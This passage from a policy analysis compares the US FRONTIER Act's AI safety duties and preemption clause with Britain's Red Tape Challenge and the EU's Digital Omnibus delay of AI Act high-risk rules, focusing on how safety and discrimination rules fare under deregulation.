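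The FRONTIER Act would create an emergency order that gives the government a more secure power to stop a dangerous model than it has now, but less freedom in using it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would expire after 45 days. A final one would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and then go to court. The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on those grounds. Officials could no longer use a sudden export-control directive like the one that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, unless it rested on other grounds.

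### Would the duties last longer in federal law?

A federal statute would protect the safety duties from a governor's change of mind and from most legal claims based on interstate commerce. It would also let state attorneys general sue to enforce the duties, so that, according to Trahan's office, the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". The end of federal disparate-impact enforcement under Title VII showed why that protection is valuable.

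The law's weak point is the discretion it gives the Commerce Department. A new under secretary, appointed by the commerce secretary, would license the inspectors and set the minimum contents of each company's plan. The under secretary could also raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by rule, which would release companies from their duties. The summary mentions no power to lower the thresholds. An administration that disliked the law could therefore weaken it without going back to Congress, by choosing undemanding inspectors, requiring little in the plans or raising the thresholds. States could not fill the gap with their own rules.

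Under the June draft, states would have regained their powers after three years, though DLA Piper reads the federal transparency and audit duties as lapsing on the same schedule. The preemption clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no end date but covers fewer subjects. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. A state could argue that a duty it already imposes isn't "new", but the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at.

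Discrimination rules would fare better under this clause than under the June draft, because a duty to test a model for bias does not concern catastrophic risk. The bill also expressly lets states apply civil rights laws to businesses that use AI. The leading preemption bill in Congress would therefore leave in place the kind of state law that the administration attacks most.

Reactions to the revision were warmer but still divided. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside auditing of AI, called it "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the revision would still preempt state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations.

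By September, the bill had not moved beyond the two committees it was referred to on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven other AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### What the November elections change

The Democratic victories of November 2026 make a bare moratorium like the one proposed in 2025 very unlikely to pass. Republicans could not pass one when they controlled both chambers, and from January they will control neither. Democrats will choose which bills reach a vote, and they are planning many. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) predicts new legislation on both AI systems and data centres.

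Democrats in Congress don't agree on what should replace state laws, or whether anything should. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and members who wanted sweeping regulation, and reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut Trahan's draft. A bill that set federal duties and let states go further would suit the second group, but Trump could veto it. The FRONTIER Act is closer to something both parties might accept, because it would give Republicans a single national standard and Democrats binding safety duties. If the parties don't reach a compromise, the state laws stay as they are.

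The elections have less direct effect on the three existing laws than on the chances that other states will copy them, since California, New York and Illinois already had Democratic governors. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. They also won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, which would matter if Congress let state attorneys general enforce a federal law. More state laws would give developers a stronger reason to want a national standard, which could increase pressure for preemption.

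Congress will also question federal officials more closely. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects Democrats to ask how the government's testing centre has changed since it was twice renamed and whether it has stayed independent. The firm advises companies to check that any voluntary promises match what they are telling regulators and attorneys general. That advice applies particularly to frontier developers, whose published plans are already binding in California. New York and Illinois will add their own requirements in January, at about the time the new Congress meets. Companies will therefore probably have paid to comply with all three states' laws before Congress votes on preemption.

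## Do reviews in Britain and the European Union show the same pattern?

Reviews in Britain and the European Union show the same pattern only in part. Britain's Red Tape Challenge, which began in 2011, trimmed discrimination law, but it cut ordinary workplace safety law at least as much and spared the rules against industrial disasters. In 2026 the European Union postponed the part of its AI Act that deals with biased decisions in hiring and credit, while its duties on the most powerful AI models took effect on time. That resembles the American split between safety and discrimination. But the European delay also covers AI in products such as lifts and toys, and the technical standards that companies were waiting for really were late.

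### How the Red Tape Challenge sorted rules

David Cameron, then prime minister, launched the Red Tape Challenge on 7 April 2011 with his *Letter from the Prime Minister on cutting red tape*. The government would put more than 21,000 regulations online, sector by sector, and ask the public whether each should be scrapped, replaced with something other than regulation, simplified, made less burdensome in practice, or kept. OIRA had also asked the public in its nomination rounds, but those covered only the rules that people nominated.

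Cameron also gave ministers three months to justify a regulation, or it would be scrapped, according to the UK government's *Red Tape Challenge kicks off*. A ministerial "star chamber" then made the decision, according to Legal Futures' *Government targets legal services regulation in 'Red Tape Challenge'*. The American inventory of 2025 put a similar burden on officials who wanted to keep a suspect rule.

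The presumption was weaker than it sounded. The UK government's *3,000 regulations to be reformed or slashed* (2014) reports the decisions on the 5,662 regulations that ministers had examined by January 2014.

| Decision | Regulations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 2,410 | 43% |
| Improve, with a practical benefit | 1,276 | 23% |
| Scrap, to tidy the statute book | 1,042 | 18% |
| Improve, to tidy the statute book | 677 | 12% |
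| Scrap, with a practical benefit | 100 | 2% |
| Undecided, or not in force anyway | 157 | 3% |

Cameron's headline figure of more than 3,000 rules combined the four middle groups of scrapped and improved rules. More than half of those changes were tidying up. BuzzFeed's *The Government's War On Red Tape Will Only Scrap 100 Regulations* found that only 33 of the 100 substantive repeals had happened. Ministers expected the changes together to save businesses over £850 million a year, but the independent committee that checks such estimates had by then confirmed less than half of that. This closely resembles the American accounts for fiscal 2025, in which most of the credited actions left the federal code unchanged.

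### Equality law

The Equality Act 2010 was less than a year old when the Red Tape Challenge began, and it had already simplified the law by replacing nine major laws. Brightmine's *Government launches Red Tape Challenge* reports that equality and employment law stayed open for comment throughout the planned two years, while retail rules were open for four weeks.

Theresa May, the home secretary, announced the outcome in *Equalities red tape challenge* in May 2012. She left the core of the act alone, including its ban on indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact. Among other changes, she said the government would repeal a duty on public bodies to consider social and economic inequality. She also delayed a right to claim for discrimination on two grounds at once, such as race and sex, and a duty to adapt the shared parts of buildings for disabled people. Like Colorado's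 AI act, these three provisions were easy to stop because they had not yet taken effect.

The government then consulted on repealing several provisions that were in force. One made employers liable if customers or other outsiders had harassed an employee at least twice before and the employer had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Equally Ours' *Government response to consultation on employer liability for harassment* records 80 replies, of which 57 opposed repeal and 16 supported it. Every business organisation that replied supported repeal. The government replied that very few people on either side had offered quantifiable evidence, and went ahead with the repeal.

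The government also went ahead and abolished the official questionnaire that people could send to an employer they suspected of discrimination. Only 15 percent of respondents had supported this, according to Stevens's *Repeal of equality provisions confirmed*, but ministers thought the procedure "prescriptive and potentially threatening to employers". People could still ask questions informally, and a tribunal could still hold an evasive answer against the employer. The change kept the right to bring a case but made the case harder to prove, much like the American plan to stop collecting employers' figures on race and sex.

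Alongside the cuts, ministers kept for the time being tribunals' power to recommend changes across a whole workforce. They also gave tribunals a new power to order a pay audit when an employer lost an equal pay case.

Parliament passed the repeals in the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013. The harassment rule was due to end in October 2013 and the questionnaire in April 2014, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Equality and regulatory reform*. In a 2018 case, the Court of Appeal suggested that employers would now be liable for harassment by outsiders only in exceptional circumstances, as the law firm Wrigleys explains.

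In its response to the UK government's *Consultation on sexual harassment in the workplace*, a later Conservative government promised to legislate again. The UK Parliament's *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2025) restored the liability in a stricter form. Employers must take "all reasonable steps", and they can be liable even if there were no earlier incidents. Ministers set the start for 30 October 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *New Harassment And Trade Union-related Rights And Duties Will Come Into Force* (2026). The repeal therefore lasted 13 years, longer than most of the American repeals that courts or later administrations undid.

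### Workplace safety

Safety law was cut far more, at least on paper. Ragnar Löfstedt, a risk specialist at King's College London, reviewed it in 2011, using comments from the challenge. He found the framework broadly right, but the government still promised to scrap or improve 84 percent of health and safety regulations. By March 2015 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, had halved their number, according to the UK government's *A final progress report on implementation of health and safety reforms* (2015).

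Ministers insisted that workers had lost no protection, which is believable for most of the regulations. One new set of rules on mines, for instance, replaced 45 old ones. The UK government's *Boosting business by easing health and safety burden* puts the savings to business from HSE's rule changes at £21.25 million over the Parliament, of which £19.6 million came from the construction rules. Apart from those, halving the rulebook saved businesses very little.

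The more important changes would barely show in a count of regulations. HSE made 33,000 proactive inspections in 2010/11 and about 21,600 a year later. Local councils, which cover shops and offices, cut theirs by 95 percent between 2009/10 and 2013/14, to 6,300, with most of the fall at lower-risk premises. But HSE also started charging firms for the time its inspectors spent on serious breaches, which made being caught more expensive. The government also took powers to exempt up to 1.8 million self-employed people whose work put nobody else at risk.

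The largest legal change was to civil liability. Before it, a worker injured because an employer had breached a safety regulation could usually sue over the breach itself. Some regulations imposed strict liability, so an employer could be liable for a machine failure even if it had maintained the machine properly. After the change, an injured worker had to prove negligence unless a regulation expressly allowed a claim, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Notes, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* (2013).

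Löfstedt had recommended only a review of the strict-liability provisions, and the law firm Hugh James thought the government had arguably gone further than he advised. The House of Lords voted against the change on 6 March 2013 but later gave way, according to *Civil war?* (Grubb, 2013). The change applied to breaches from October 2013. The safety duties stayed, and inspectors could still enforce them. Disparate impact in American employment law has gone the opposite way, with only private lawsuits remaining.

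Ministers decided in 2011 not to reduce oversight of industries such as chemicals and offshore oil, where a single accident could kill many people. They thought the existing regulation was sound and in line with the best international practice. A later review looked for ways to make enforcement at chemical sites clearer and better coordinated while keeping the protections.

These rules are the closest British equivalent of an AI safety requirement, and their survival fits the idea that governments are reluctant to cut protection against catastrophes. But no minister could have called the danger hypothetical after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Frontier AI has had no comparable accident.

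### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on two types of "high-risk" system. The first type is stand-alone systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, assessing people for credit or marking exams. The second is systems that are regulated products or safety components of them. Companies that supply either type must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, allow for human oversight and show that the system complies before selling it.

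In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed postponing these duties in a Digital Omnibus on AI. It published a second omnibus, on data and cybersecurity, at the same time, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament approved the final text of the AI omnibus on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* came into force on 27 July, six days before the stand-alone duties would have applied.

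| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for breaching those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

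For some systems the delay could last much longer than sixteen months. The act generally exempts a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin, unless its design later changes significantly. The omnibus clarified that if one unit is sold before then, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to new employers for years without checking it for bias under the act. Software rarely stays unchanged for long, which limits the loophole, but the exemption gives companies a reason to avoid major redesigns. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

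European discrimination law still applies to employers and lenders in the meantime, so a rejected applicant can bring a claim. But as in Colorado after its 2026 revision, a supplier has no separate duty under the AI law to look for bias first.

Apart from changing the dates, the lawmakers cut less from the bias rules than from the product safety rules. They narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI meant only for convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people or property. They also moved AI in machinery from the act's main regime to separate machinery law, under which the Commission must write consistent requirements by August 2028.

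On bias, European lawmakers went slightly the other way. The act already let suppliers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, when they could not detect and correct bias without it. The omnibus extended this permission, with its safeguards, to companies that use such systems and to makers of other AI. The new permission is optional, but European lawmakers called bias detection "a substantial public interest" while American officials were moving in the opposite direction.

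The omnibus also banned AI "nudification" tools, the kind of ban that the US Justice Department opposes in Minnesota.

Critics who wanted a lighter AI Act were disappointed by the omnibus. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called its changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought the EU had only gained time. This criticism is fairly good evidence that the high-risk duties survived in substance.

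### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Every supplier of these models has some duties, mostly about documentation and copyright. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

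These duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the omnibus did not defer them. The omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with powers to inspect premises and impose fines.

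The closest European counterpart to California's safety law took effect on time, but the closest counterpart to Colorado's discrimination act did not. The European safety duties are also mandatory and public, unlike the current federal framework in the United States.

### Were the standards simply late?

A plainer explanation for the different timing is that the technical standards were late. The high-risk duties are broad, and companies were to rely on detailed standards to meet them. A system that follows an official European standard counts as complying with the duties that standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August. The first standard, on quality management,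 came out only in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

Some member states were also late in setting up the authorities to supervise the rules. The lawmakers gave both delays as their reasons. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* likewise describes the aim as making sure companies had the standards before they had to comply.

The standards bodies had missed both deadlines before the Commission proposed the omnibus, which supports this explanation. The Commission's first draft also tied the start of the duties to the standards and other support being ready, and set the dates now in the law as the latest possible start. The delay covered product safety as well as hiring and credit, which suggests that discrimination rules were not the real target.

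But the duties on general-purpose models went ahead without official standards, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It relied instead on a voluntary code of practice. Companies can use the code to show how they comply, although following it does not bring the same legal presumption as following official standards would. The Commission could perhaps have offered a similar stopgap for hiring software.

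That would have been much harder for the high-risk duties. The model duties fall on a small number of developers who deal with one regulator in Brussels. The high-risk duties fall on suppliers and users in many industries, under authorities in 27 countries, and some of those authorities did not yet exist. Late standards probably explain most of the delay, and the small number of AI developers explains why the model duties could work without standards.

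Priorities could still matter. Companies help to write European standards, so the firms that will bear the duties have some influence over how soon the standards are ready. The months before December 2027 will be a better test than anything so far. If the standards are finished and the EU postpones the hiring rules again, late standards will no longer be much of an excuse.

### Lawmakers instead of agencies

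Legislatures made the European and British changes to statutes, whereas agencies have made most American repeals since 2025. British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so nobody could get the harassment repeal overturned in court the way insurers did with Reagan's repeal of the car restraint rule. Opponents had to wait for a government that wanted to restore the rule. In the EU, the Commission could not postpone the hiring rules by itself. It needed the European Parliament and the Council to pass the changes, and the final version included new bans.

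British ministers objected to the burden of particular provisions, and European lawmakers objected mainly to the timetable. Neither review attacked the idea behind discrimination law, and neither had a real counterpart to the American campaign against disparate impact. Without such a campaign, discrimination rules did no worse than ordinary safety rules, and only the rules on catastrophic harm stood out as protected.
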